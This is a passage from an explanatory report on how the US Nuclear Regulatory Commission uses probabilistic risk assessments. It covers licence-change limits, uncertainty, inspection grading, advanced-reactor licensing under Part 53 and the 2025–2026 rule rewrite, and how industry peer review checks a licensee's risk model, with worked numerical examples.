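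Defence in depth is harder to show, because the plant would have one generator instead of its usual two for up to two weeks. The NRC accepts that plants sometimes operate with equipment out of service, but the licensee must show either that this will be rare enough or that the time allowed for the repair is proportionate to the equipment's importance. Suppose the licensee offers to park a mobile generator outside and have workers connect it by hand if the grid fails. NRC staff could object that the plant would be relying on a procedure instead of installed equipment. They could also object that the mobile generator shares a fuel supply with the remaining diesel, so contaminated fuel would stop both, or that the licensee can't show that workers would reliably connect it in time during an emergency.

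Staff could refuse the request for any of these reasons, even though the calculated increase is less than a third of the Region II maximum. They base the decision on their own judgement of the whole application, and the licensee has to satisfy every principle. A better proposal might use a permanently installed third generator with its own fuel tank.

The discretion can also work in the licensee's favour. If the calculated increase were slightly above 10⁻⁵, the licensee could argue that the PRA left out a benefit. For example, overhauling the generator while the reactor is running might keep both generators available during shutdowns. The licensee would also have to check for drawbacks the PRA left out, such as extra work for the operators.

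If the NRC approved the change, the licensee would monitor how often each generator failed and compare the results with the rates in the PRA. It would also need a programme for checking what other equipment was out of service before it started an overhaul. This check is important because the guidelines use yearly averages. During the overhaul, the example plant would run at a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the benchmark, even though its yearly average would be well below the benchmark. In 1997 NRC staff considered adding limits for such temporary conditions to the guide but postponed the decision. They did draft additional guidance on temporary risk for changes to permitted outage times.

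### How the NRC handles uncertainty

The figure of 4 × 10⁻⁵ summarizes a range of possible values. Analysts assign a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as the failure rate of a pump, and combine these distributions to get one for CDF. The NRC compares the mean of that distribution with the guidelines.

In *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*, the agency's senior staff official told the commissioners which other options the staff had considered (Callan, 1997). One was to require a high level of confidence, for example that 95 per cent of the distribution falls below the guideline. Another was to set one limit for the mean and a higher one for the 95th percentile. The staff saw no clear theoretical advantage in any option. A high percentile could give false assurance because the shape of the distribution far from its centre is partly arbitrary, although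 the mean is also sensitive to those extreme values. The staff chose the mean largely because the Commission had intended its safety goals to be compared with means.

The choice of statistic can decide whether a plant passes. According to Callan, the mean in typical PRAs falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. Suppose the example plant's CDF follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the mean of 4 × 10⁻⁵ is at the 75th percentile. The median is then about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and the 95th percentile about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The plant's mean is below the benchmark of 10⁻⁴, but the plant would fail if the NRC applied the benchmark to the 95th percentile.

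Even calculating the mean takes care. Suppose analysts think that a certain type of pump fails either 1 time in 100 or 3 times in 100, and consider the two rates equally likely. Whichever rate is right applies to every pump of that type, so the mean probability that two such pumps both fail is (0.01² + 0.03²)/2 = 0.0005. This is 25 per cent higher than the 0.0004 obtained by squaring the mean rate of 0.02. The licensee has to account for this effect or show that it does not matter to the decision.

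A distribution of this kind mostly covers uncertainty about the inputs. Analysts may also disagree about the model itself, such as how operators behave under stress, how often common-cause failures happen, or whether the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps survive without cooling. The NRC asks licensees to identify the assumptions that could change the decision and to run sensitivity studies, which repeat the calculation with reasonable alternatives. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its basis is at least as sound as the original's.

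In the generator example, the request would stay in Region II if a different model of common-cause failure doubled the increase to 6 × 10⁻⁶, but it would move to Region I if that model quadrupled the increase to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The licensee could then argue that the alternative model does not apply to its plant, or offer further safeguards or closer monitoring. Callan acknowledged that critics might find this approach too subjective, but replied that a single distribution covering every source of uncertainty would be just as subjective and would make the analysts' judgements harder to see. This is a good argument for sensitivity studies, although they can only show the effect of alternatives that somebody thought to test.

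The remaining difficulty is that many PRAs leave out some of the risk. The guidelines are meant for a full assessment that includes fires, floods, earthquakes and periods of shutdown. Suppose the example plant's figure of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ covers only accidents that begin with faults inside the plant. If fires added 5 × 10⁻⁵ and earthquakes 2 × 10⁻⁵, the total would be 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and the plant would no longer qualify for a Region II increase.

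When a PRA leaves out part of a plant's risk, the NRC allows the licensee to extend the PRA, calculate an upper bound for the missing risk, or limit the change so that it does not affect the unmodelled risk. A qualitative argument may be enough when the calculated risk is far below the guideline. If a missing hazard could alter the decision and the NRC has endorsed a technical standard for modelling it, the agency expects the licensee to use a PRA that meets the standard.

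It is mathematically valid to add the risk estimates for different hazards, but analysts often model lesser hazards more pessimistically to save work. The total can therefore mix realistic estimates with deliberately high ones, and reviewers need to know which is which. Probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) still cannot model some influences on risk, such as how well the company runs the plant, which is one more reason to keep defence in depth.

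### Small increases that add up

A licensee could make a series of requests that each pass the test. If the example plant received approval for 20 changes that each added 3 × 10⁻⁶, its CDF would reach 10⁻⁴:

4 × 10⁻⁵ + 20 × (3 × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁴

The NRC therefore prefers each new request to start from a PRA that already includes the effects of earlier ones. The licensee has to list any earlier changes not yet in the model, with the calculated effect of each on CDF and LERF. The staff also want evidence that the licensee uses its PRA to find ways to reduce risk as well as to relax requirements.

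Licensees may combine several changes in one request so that reductions in risk offset increases. The owner of the example plant might pair the longer outages with a second connection to the grid. However, the NRC does not allow a licensee to accept more risk from relatively likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. This restriction makes sense because earthquake estimates are so uncertain that the licensee could be exchanging a well-understood increase for a reduction that exists mainly in the model.

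### The 1997 debate over very small increases

The NRC's June 1997 draft guide had no category for very small increases in risk. Plants below the benchmarks for total CDF and LERF could propose small increases, but plants above them could propose only changes that reduced risk or were "risk-neutral".

Industry commenters objected to the CDF benchmark of 10⁻⁴. They argued that it was much stricter than the health objectives in the safety goals, and that many plants would exceed it once they counted every kind of accident. They also warned that it would discourage licensees from estimating risks such as those during shutdown, because a more complete PRA would give a higher total and the plant could lose its right to propose increases. This last objection was serious because the NRC wanted more complete PRAs.

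The staff kept the benchmarks but reconsidered the ban on increases at plants above them. They were mainly concerned that they and the licensees would spend a great deal of effort on changes too small to estimate meaningfully. According to Callan, minor choices in a calculation could easily shift CDF by more than 10⁻⁶. One such choice is the cut-off below which the software ignores improbable accident sequences. Many apparently neutral changes might therefore be tiny increases, which made "risk-neutral" an impractical standard.

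The argument against relaxing the rule was that plants already above the benchmarks could move further above them, though only in very small steps. Callan recommended allowing such steps anyway and defined "very small" as 1 per cent of each benchmark (10⁻⁶ for CDF and 10⁻⁷ for LERF). If there were signs that a plant was above a benchmark, the licensee would have to explain why it could not practicably make the change in a way that reduced risk.

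The Commission approved the recommendation in March 1998, on the condition that licensees track the cumulative effect of their changes and that NRC staff monitor it (Hoyle, 1998, *Staff Requirements*). Chairman Jackson and Commissioner Dicus agreed with the overall decision on the guide, while Commissioners Diaz and McGaffigan disagreed with parts of it (NRC, 1998, *Commission Voting Record*).

The NRC acknowledges that, in theory, it could let licensees drop any measure not needed for adequate protection if the measure does little to reduce risk or costs more than its safety benefits justify. It decided against this because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems continue to emerge even in a mature industry. It wants plants to operate with a prudent margin above the legal minimum.

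The condition on cumulative effects has a weakness, however, because it requires adding up changes smaller than 10⁻⁶. One of the staff's reasons for that threshold was that PRA models cannot reliably resolve smaller changes. Random errors would partly cancel out over a long series, but an error common to all the estimates, such as an overlooked cause of failure, would not. A hundred changes that each added slightly less than 10⁻⁶ would together add almost 10⁻⁴, which is the benchmark for the whole plant.

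## What else do nuclear regulators decide with risk estimates, and how is that changing?

The NRC also uses risk estimates to decide how carefully a licensee must look after each piece of equipment, what fire protection a plant needs, how serious an inspection finding is, and which accidents the designer of a new reactor must plan for. Companies can usually choose whether to use the risk-informed method, but the NRC uses risk estimates to grade inspection findings at every operating plant. An executive order in May 2025 prompted the NRC to rewrite its rules. Its proposals would extend several of these uses and let companies act on their own estimates more often without asking the agency first.

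### Sorting equipment by importance

Under the traditional rules, equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it to cope with a design basis accident. The licensee must give this equipment "special treatment", such as extra testing, quality checks and proof that a motor can survive steam and radiation. The NRC's *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* describes special treatment as requirements that go beyond normal industrial practice to give more assurance that the equipment will work. This classification ignores probability, and PRAs showed that it was a poor guide to importance, because some safety-related equipment hardly affects CDF and some other equipment affects it a great deal.

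In *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the NRC gave licensees an alternative, known as 10 CFR 50.69 after its place in the regulations. A licensee that adopts it sorts equipment into four risk-informed safety classes (RISC):

| | Important to safety in practice | Of low importance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1: keeps special treatment | RISC-3: leaves most special treatment |
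| Not safety-related | RISC-2: licensee must make sure it performs as the PRA assumes | RISC-4: ordinary industrial practice |

Analysts start by calculating two measures for each component in the PRA: the share of CDF that comes from accidents in which the component fails, and the factor by which CDF would rise if the component were certain to fail. Under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, a component may be important if the share exceeds 0.5 per cent or the factor exceeds 2.

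In the invented reactor with two independent backup cooling systems, system A is important because CDF would be 100 times higher if it were certain to fail. A heater keeps A's pump room from freezing. If the heater causes one in 500 of A's failures, it accounts for 0.2 per cent of CDF. If losing the heater would raise A's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.015, CDF would be 1.5 times higher without it. Both results are below the limits, so the heater could go into RISC-3.

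A panel of plant experts then reviews the ranking and considers defence in depth and any hazards missing from the PRA. The licensee must also estimate how much CDF and LERF would rise if less attention made all its RISC-3 equipment less reliable at once, typically by multiplying the failure rates by three to five. The increase must be small. The multiplier is a judgement, because licensees had little experience of running safety-related equipment this way when the NRC wrote the rule.

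Adopting 50.69 is voluntary and needs the NRC's approval. A licensee that adopts it must sort whole systems, not just the components whose requirements it would like to relax. The deterministic requirements on what equipment must do remain. A RISC-3 pump must still be able to perform its function in a design basis accident, but the licensee needs less proof that it can.

### Fire protection

In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled emergency cooling equipment. In 1980 the NRC issued detailed rules for separating the cables of redundant safety systems. For example, a licensee can build a barrier that withstands fire for three hours, or leave a 20-foot gap with nothing flammable in it and install fire detectors and automatic fire suppression.

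Since 2004, licensees have been able to follow NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association, a US body that writes fire codes. For each area of the plant, the licensee can either meet deterministic rules or use fire modelling or a risk estimate to show that a different arrangement is acceptable.

Suppose the cables of two safety systems run only 12 feet apart. The licensee estimates that a fire starts in the room once in 1,000 years, that 1 fire in 50 damages both sets of cables, and that operators then fail to cool the core by other means 1 time in 10. Leaving the cables where they are adds:

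10⁻³ × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The NRC would compare this figure with the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 and count it as a small increase. The licensee must still show that enough defence in depth and safety margin remain. It must also keep basic protections, such as a trained fire brigade and a reliable water supply, and a low risk estimate alone does not exempt it.

After the switch, the licensee can make some changes to its fire protection without prior approval. The NRC's standard licence condition limits each change to an increase of 10⁻⁷ per year in CDF and 10⁻⁸ per year in LERF, a tenth of what the agency calls "very small" in other licensing decisions.

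### Grading what inspectors find

In April 2000 the NRC introduced a system of plant oversight that relies more on risk estimates, as Coyne (2024) describes in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*. When inspectors find that a licensee has failed to meet a requirement or standard, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure, the NRC grades the finding by colour. For most findings about reactor safety, the grade depends on how much the failure increased risk:

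| Colour | Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |

Inspectors first use a set of screening questions, which settle many minor cases as green. For the rest, an analyst calculates the increase with one of the NRC's own plant models and accounts for how long the problem lasted. Take the plant from the previous section, whose CDF rises from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ while one of its diesel generators is out. If a mechanic's mistake disabled a generator for 30 days before anyone noticed, the increase is:

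(2 × 10⁻⁴ − 4 × 10⁻⁵) × 30/365 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵

The finding is yellow. The same mistake would have been white if the generator had been out for a week and green if it had been out for two days. A licensee therefore has a strong reason to argue about when the generator stopped working.

The licensee must correct a green finding, but the NRC continues its normal inspections. White, yellow and red findings bring progressively more inspection and involve more senior officials. In 1995 the Commission refused to let PRA results determine how seriously it treated violations, but this system went a long way toward doing so. The NRC still grades findings on security, radiation protection and emergency planning by other criteria, and it deals separately with deliberate violations and with licensees that mislead it.

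The NRC also estimates how close actual events came to an accident. It started this programme in 1979 because Lewis and colleagues had recommended that it analyse possible warning signs of serious accidents. According to Coyne, a degraded condition counts as an accident precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. For an event such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given the equipment that was working at the time. If either figure reaches one in 1,000, the NRC reports the case to Congress.

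### Designing a reactor around a curve

The NRC wrote most of its rules for existing American power reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Many newer designs use gas, liquid metal or molten salt instead. Core damage is a poor measure for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid, and a list of design basis accidents for water-cooled reactors may include events that are impossible in the newer designs and omit important ones.

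In its guidance NEI 18-04, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed a way to choose the accidents. The designer builds a PRA and lists the event sequences, each running from an initiating event through the response of the plant's systems to any release of radioactivity. The designer categorizes each sequence by its estimated frequency, plots that frequency against the radiation dose a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days, and compares the point with a target curve.

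| Category | Frequency per plant-year | Target dose |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Above 10⁻² | 1 rem, or less if the event is expected more than once in ten years |
| Design basis event | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | Rises from 1 to 25 rem as frequency falls |
| Beyond design basis event | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | Rises from 25 to 750 rem as frequency falls |

The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, and a sudden dose of 750 rem would probably be fatal. The curve therefore permits severe consequences only for very rare sequences. The curve is a reference for judging how much margin a design has, so a point below it does not guarantee approval. The designer also adds up the risk from all sequences and compares the total with the two health objectives in the NRC's safety goals. The Commission declined to make those goals licensing standards for existing plants,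 but NEI 18-04 uses them as targets for individual designs.

A single assumption can change a sequence's category. In the invented reactor, the sequence in which both cooling systems fail has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ if the failures are independent, which makes it a beyond design basis event with a target of about 70 rem. Including the shared cause of failure raises the frequency to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which makes the sequence a design basis event and lowers the target to about 22 rem. Overlooking the shared cause would therefore put the sequence in the wrong category and make the target about three times too lenient. NEI 18-04 has designers consider the uncertainty in the frequency as well as the mean, to guard against misclassifying borderline cases.

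Part of the NEI 18-04 method is still deterministic. For each design basis event, the designer constructs an accident in which only safety-related equipment works, analyses it conservatively and shows that the dose stays within 25 rem, the limit in the NRC's regulations. The designer must evaluate defence in depth separately. Applicants do not have to follow NEI 18-04, but those that do need a PRA.

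### Part 53

A company can use NEI 18-04 under either of the NRC's older sets of licensing rules. Part 50 has separate permits for construction and operation, while Part 52 allows a combined licence. Part 52 already requires an applicant for a combined licence to describe its PRA and the results, and requires the holder to maintain and update the model. Both sets of rules contain requirements written for large water-cooled reactors, so a company with a different design may need many exemptions.

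In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules for any type of reactor. The resulting rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. They are more "performance-based" than the older rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains that performance-based rules specify a measurable outcome and let the applicant choose how to achieve it. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that Part 53 is optional and that the older routes remain open.

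The draft rule that the NRC published for comment in 2024 gave PRA a larger role than the older rules do. Applicants would have had to carry out a PRA and use it, together with other engineering methods, to identify event sequences, classify equipment and assess the plant's overall risk. The draft also kept a deterministic analysis of design basis accidents, with the 25 rem limit. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the final rule lets designers use risk analyses to determine their safety and security requirements. Companies can choose whether to apply under this rule, but those that do make risk analysis part of their basic case for a licence.

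### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had nine months to propose changes and 18 months to issue final rules, making the final deadline 23 November 2026.

The largest reactor proposal came out in July 2026, more than four months after the first deadline, and was still a proposal on 22 October. That day the NRC finalised a separate rule, which Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The rule lets commercial licence applicants use test data and analyses from government demonstration reactors if they identify any differences that could affect safety.

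The July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give risk estimates more influence in several ways. One responds to an instruction in the order to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Draft guidance would sort accidents by the frequency of the initiating event:

- At 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year or more, the applicant would use traditional conservative analysis.
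- Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, it could use realistic assumptions and count on equipment that is not safety-related, but would have to show adequate defence in depth and margins.
- Below 10⁻⁶, it would not have to analyse the event unless another regulation required it.

The guidance uses the upper 95 per cent confidence bound of the frequency, which is more cautious than the mean that the NRC uses for licence changes. Even so, the ACRS suggested adding limits on consequences within each category, because risk depends on consequences as well as frequency. It also warned that the guidance could be confused with NEI 18-04, which sorts whole sequences by different cut-offs. In the invented reactor, the loss of normal cooling happens once in ten years and would be a design basis event under the new guidance. Under NEI 18-04, the sequence in which both backups then fail has a much lower frequency and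 may belong to a different category.

The proposal would also affect which changes a licensee can make without asking the NRC. The existing rule, 10 CFR 50.59, allows many changes only if they cause no "more than minimal" increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. The NRC would let licensees use PRA results to show that a change meets this standard. The ACRS gives the limits as increases of less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ in CDF and 5 × 10⁻⁸ in LERF, with total CDF below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵.

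These increases are half of what the NRC calls very small, and in 1997 Callan doubted that PRAs could resolve changes of that size. The ACRS considers risk assessments more mature now and thinks decades of outside reviews have reduced concerns about their quality. Repeated changes could still add up, and the cap on total risk would stop them only if the licensee kept its PRA accurate and up to date.

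PRA could also affect what a company builds before it has a permit. The July proposal would narrow the legal definition of construction to cover only equipment whose safety function could suffer from poor construction. An applicant following NEI 18-04 would use its PRA to help classify the equipment, and the NRC expects that items with a negligible effect on safety would usually fall outside the definition. The company could install those items before the agency finished reviewing its application and, presumably, the PRA.

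Applicants could also propose risk-informed alternatives to fixed acceptance criteria and depart from the General Design Criteria without seeking an exemption. They would have to justify each alternative and maintain defence in depth and safety margins. Another proposal, from September 2026, would tie earthquake design requirements more closely to risk and, as gHale reported, reduce routine reporting and record-keeping.

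One of the new thresholds does not depend on how likely safety equipment is to fail. To decide how thoroughly a company must study its site, the NRC would ask for the dose at the site boundary if that equipment failed on a large scale. A reactor with a dose below 25 rem would face lighter requirements. This rewards designs that contain little radioactive material or hold on to it without active systems.

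### The case for speed and the case for caution

Supporters argue that the old rules make companies pay for precautions that do little for safety. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said in the NRC's announcement of the July proposal (2026) that the regulations had not kept pace with new technologies and energy needs, and that the agency was removing "unnecessary conservatism". A small reactor may hold far less radioactive material than a large one, so the same rules can cost very different amounts for the same reduction in harm. Replacing routine exemptions with clear alternatives would also make decisions more predictable. The NRC estimates net savings of $1.86 billion for itself and the industry, or $802 million at a 7 per cent discount rate, but these figures don't measure whether accidents would become more likely.

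Procedures can cause delay too. Hearings on contested licence applications often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Under a rule the NRC finalised in October, hearings will start while staff are still reviewing the application, and most should finish in about a year. The rule doesn't change the standards for getting a licence.

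Critics worry more about who will check a PRA, and how much time they will have, than about the use of PRA itself. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the NRC, argued in 2025 that the executive order would weaken independent oversight. The order sets an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. A deadline can prevent needless delay, but it also leaves reviewers less time to investigate a weak assumption they find late in the process.

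Some supporters of reform share part of this concern. McGuire, commenting for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that favours advanced reactors, urged the NRC to avoid contradictions between its overlapping proposals and to keep enough guardrails. The ACRS supported the July proposal in broad terms but warned that its breadth and speed could produce inconsistencies, and that removing prescriptive rules could introduce new weaknesses. It also questioned the draft guidance's statement that a reactor has adequate defence in depth if it complies with Part 50 or Part 52. The committee argued that this is true of the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC wrote Part 50, but not obviously true of designs with new coolants and little operating experience. Analysts also have the fewest failure records for these designs.

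The committee recommended that the NRC focus its early audits of self-approved changes on how licensees had judged defence in depth and safety margins. The agency could then catch poor judgements, but only after licensees had acted on them.

The committee's role is shrinking. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, in support. The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, a shortened procedure the agency can use for changes it believes are uncontroversial, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). A narrower role could give the committee more time for unfamiliar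 designs, where its advice is most useful, but it would also mean fewer independent reviews of designs that look familiar, including any whose risk estimates repeat an old mistake.

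## How does a regulator judge a risk model that the company built?

A licensee that asks the NRC for a change usually supplies the supporting risk estimate, and it benefits if the estimate is low. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, the staff rely on a published technical standard for PRAs and on independent specialists who compare each PRA with it. The staff do not normally rebuild the model to check it. They can instead concentrate on the assumptions that matter most to the decision and on any weaknesses the specialists found.

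The NRC uses the term "PRA acceptability", formerly "technical adequacy", for whether a PRA is good enough for the decision it supports. Acceptability depends on the PRA's scope, level of detail and technical quality, and on how closely it matches the plant. A PRA can therefore be acceptable for one request and not for another. A licensee may need only part of its model when it wants to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer, but the whole model when it wants to sort all its equipment by importance.

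### The standard

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) began work on PRA standards in 1998. The NRC endorses their 2009 edition, which covers core damage and large early releases only in accidents that begin while the reactor is producing power. These include accidents that start with equipment faults, fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds.

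ASME (2013) explains in its training material that the standard defines "what" a PRA must contain and leaves "how" to the analyst. The standard divides the work into technical elements. The table lists the elements of a Level 1 PRA of faults inside the plant and shows where each appears in the invented reactor with two backup cooling systems, A and B.

| Technical element | What the analyst works out | In the invented reactor |
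|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Which disturbances could lead to core damage, and how often they happen | Loss of normal cooling, 0.1 per year |
| Success criteria | Which equipment is enough to protect the core | Either A or B alone |
| Accident sequences | What can follow each disturbance | Core damage if A and B both fail |
| Systems | How each safety system can fail | A pump that does not start, a closed valve |
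| Parameter estimation | How likely each failure is | 0.01 for A, 0.02 for B |
| Human reliability | How likely people are to make errors that matter | A technician reassembles both pumps wrongly |
| Quantification | The total CDF and its main causes | 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ with the shared cause |

Each element has a few high-level requirements that state its objectives in general terms. Each high-level requirement has supporting requirements, which set the minimum an analyst must do to meet the objective. Initiating event analysis, for example, has four high-level requirements and 33 supporting ones.

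Under one supporting requirement, IE-A5, analysts must "PERFORM a systematic evaluation of each system" to find failures that could start an accident. The method depends on the capability category, a grade from I to III. Analysts can choose the method in Categories I and II, but in Category III they must use failure modes and effects analysis (listing the ways each part can fail and working out the consequences) or a similarly systematic process.

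The next requirement, IE-A6, covers accidents that start when several things fail together. Suppose a plant has two cooling-water pumps and loses its normal cooling only if both stop. In Category II, analysts must include both causes that stop the two pumps together, such as debris in a shared intake, and cases where one pump breaks down while the other is out for maintenance. In Category III, they must also include cases where both pumps break down for unrelated reasons.

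The categories generally differ in how detailed and realistic the model is and how much it uses the plant's own data instead of industry averages. The NRC's *Assessing the Technical Adequacy of the Advanced Light-Water Reactor Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016) describes Category I as less detailed and more generic, Category II as the state of practice and Category III as the state of the art. Reviewers assign a category to each supporting requirement, so a PRA has no overall grade.

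The NRC expects Category II to be enough for most requests, but not all. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (Regulatory Guide 1.200, 2020) gives the example of pipe failures, which analysts do not usually include in a plant's PRA. A licensee that wants to change how it inspects its pipes has to add them.

The NRC considers a PRA to have met a requirement if analysts followed it for most of the plant's systems and the exceptions look like isolated oversights. The licensee must still correct the oversights or show that they do not affect its request. This rule is practical for a large model, but an isolated mistake can matter a great deal if it concerns an important pump.

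### Peer review

A licensee arranges the peer review of its own PRA, using a procedure that the industry wrote and the NRC endorsed. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020) sets out the version for newer types of reactor. The NRC says a later edition is based largely on the guide for existing plants, because the review process hardly depends on the reactor technology.

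The company first assesses its own PRA against each supporting requirement. It then asks an outside organiser, such as an association of reactor owners, to assemble a review team, usually of two to eight people. The reviewers come from electricity companies, reactor vendors and consultancies. Most need at least five years of nuclear experience, and three years in PRA or the subject they are reviewing.

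The team reviews the whole PRA broadly and examines some parts more deeply, depending on what it finds. For risks that depend on the plant's layout, such as fires and floods, reviewers should also walk through the plant to check that the model matches it. They do not have to test every part of the model against every requirement, but they must examine enough of it to agree on whether it meets each requirement that applies.

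The NRC says reviewers should not assess work that they or their immediate supervisors did or supervised. Beyond that, the industry's rules on independence are fairly loose. A reviewer may work at another plant owned by the same company, or be a contractor who is doing other work for it. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues that it is sometimes hard to find reviewers who are both completely independent and have the necessary expertise. The company also sees the reviewers' résumés and has the final say on who joins the team.

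These arrangements create a conflict of interest. A consultant may want more work from the company, and an engineer from another utility may expect the company's staff to review that utility's PRA one day. But few people outside the industry have built a reactor PRA, and a reviewer who has never done so could easily miss a subtle error. Reviewers also have to document their reasons, and the NRC can inspect their reports. Reviewers are probably good at catching one company's mistakes, but less likely to challenge a practice that most of their own employers follow.

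The team records each problem as a finding or a suggestion. The company has to resolve findings for the PRA to be technically sound, while suggestions would improve the PRA but are not essential. In the invented reactor, the PRA treats pump failures in systems A and B as independent. If a reviewer noticed that the same technician reassembles the pumps in both systems, the team would record this as a finding.

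For years there was no agreed way to confirm that a company had dealt with the findings of a peer review. An NRC working group noted this gap in a paper on peer review (NRC 2014), and in 2017 the agency accepted an industry procedure in which independent assessors check each correction. NRC staff observed some licensees using the procedure and discussed their feedback with the industry in July 2019.

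If a company adopts a method that is new to its PRA, the change counts as an upgrade, and only the affected parts need a new peer review. Routine updates, such as adding recent failure data, generally do not need one. The distinction matters because a PRA needs continual revision as equipment ages, procedures change and new data arrive.

A company can also use a PRA with open findings. The ASME/ANS standard does not require the company to close them first, but the NRC expects it to evaluate how each finding could affect the request and to make any necessary changes. The rules are stricter for newly developed methods, which were the main reason for the 2020 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200. Under the industry procedure, a company may not support a licensing request with a new method that has any open findings, but it can ask the NRC to review the method instead.

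### Endorsement with exceptions

An NRC official told the ACRS that Regulatory Guide 1.200 was "the backbone of a lot of the PRA work". Like other regulatory guides, it describes one acceptable approach, and licensees may use a different one if they can justify it.

The guide's appendices go through the ASME/ANS standard requirement by requirement. NRC staff accept most of the text, clarify wording they consider ambiguous, and add a qualification where they have a technical concern. Several of the changes make the standard stricter:

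- For IE-A5, staff added that analysts should look within systems, at individual trains of equipment, where necessary.
- In a passage on when a PRA team should use outside experts, staff changed "should" to "shall".
- One test for whether a gap in a PRA matters covered the accident sequences that make up 90 per cent of CDF or LERF. Staff raised this to 95 per cent.
- Staff were concerned that peer reviewers might think they could skip some requirements. They specified that reviewers must judge whether the PRA's assumptions are appropriate and list the supporting requirements they reviewed.

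The NRC can therefore use the industry's expertise without accepting everything the industry writes, but this process causes delays. ASME and ANS published a new edition of the standard in May 2022, and in March 2025 the NRC was still planning to revise its guide to endorse it.

If a peer review shows that the relevant parts of a PRA meet the endorsed requirements, NRC staff can generally assume the analysis is technically correct. They then focus on key assumptions, which are judgements that could change the result enough to affect the decision.

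These need separate attention because two analysts can both follow the standard and reach different answers. In the invented reactor, one analyst assumed that a tenth of system A's failures come from a cause that also disables system B. Suppose a second analyst puts the share at a fiftieth. The cause would then disable both systems 0.0002 of the time, and the CDF would be:

0.1 × (0.0002 + 0.0098 × 0.0198) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

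The first analyst's figure was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, three times the second analyst's. Only the second figure is below the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴. If the data are thin, both analysts might be able to defend their choices, and a peer review could find that both PRAs meet the standard, even though at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

The NRC expects the licensee to identify an assumption like this, report what the peer reviewers thought of it, and run sensitivity studies on it. A reader of the application would then know that whether the plant falls above or below the benchmark depends on one uncertain number.

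A licensee may not need to test alternatives to an assumption that follows a consensus method, meaning one the NRC has already used or accepted for the same kind of decision. This avoids repeating the same argument in every application, but an error in a widely used method could affect many plants without showing up in any of their sensitivity studies.

### Questions, audits and the NRC's own models

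A licensee does not send its whole PRA to the NRC with each request. According to the NRC, it submits a summary that covers:

- how it calculated the risk of the proposed change
- any changes to the plant that are not yet in the model
- any requirements of the standard that the PRA does not meet, and why this is acceptable
- the key assumptions and the peer reviewers' assessment of them
- how it resolved the relevant findings.

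The licensee keeps the model's full documentation, including the peer review reports and the history of changes. The regulator's staff can send the licensee written questions, ask for specific documents or audit the records.

Members of the public see much less. If the NRC publishes the application, they can read the licensee's argument for an assumption, but they usually cannot run the model to see how changing the assumption affects the results. Even peer reviewers may see some commercially sensitive material only in a controlled setting, such as a site visit. Outside experts could not properly review the Reactor Safety Study. The current system solves that problem for peer reviewers and the NRC, but only partly for everyone else.

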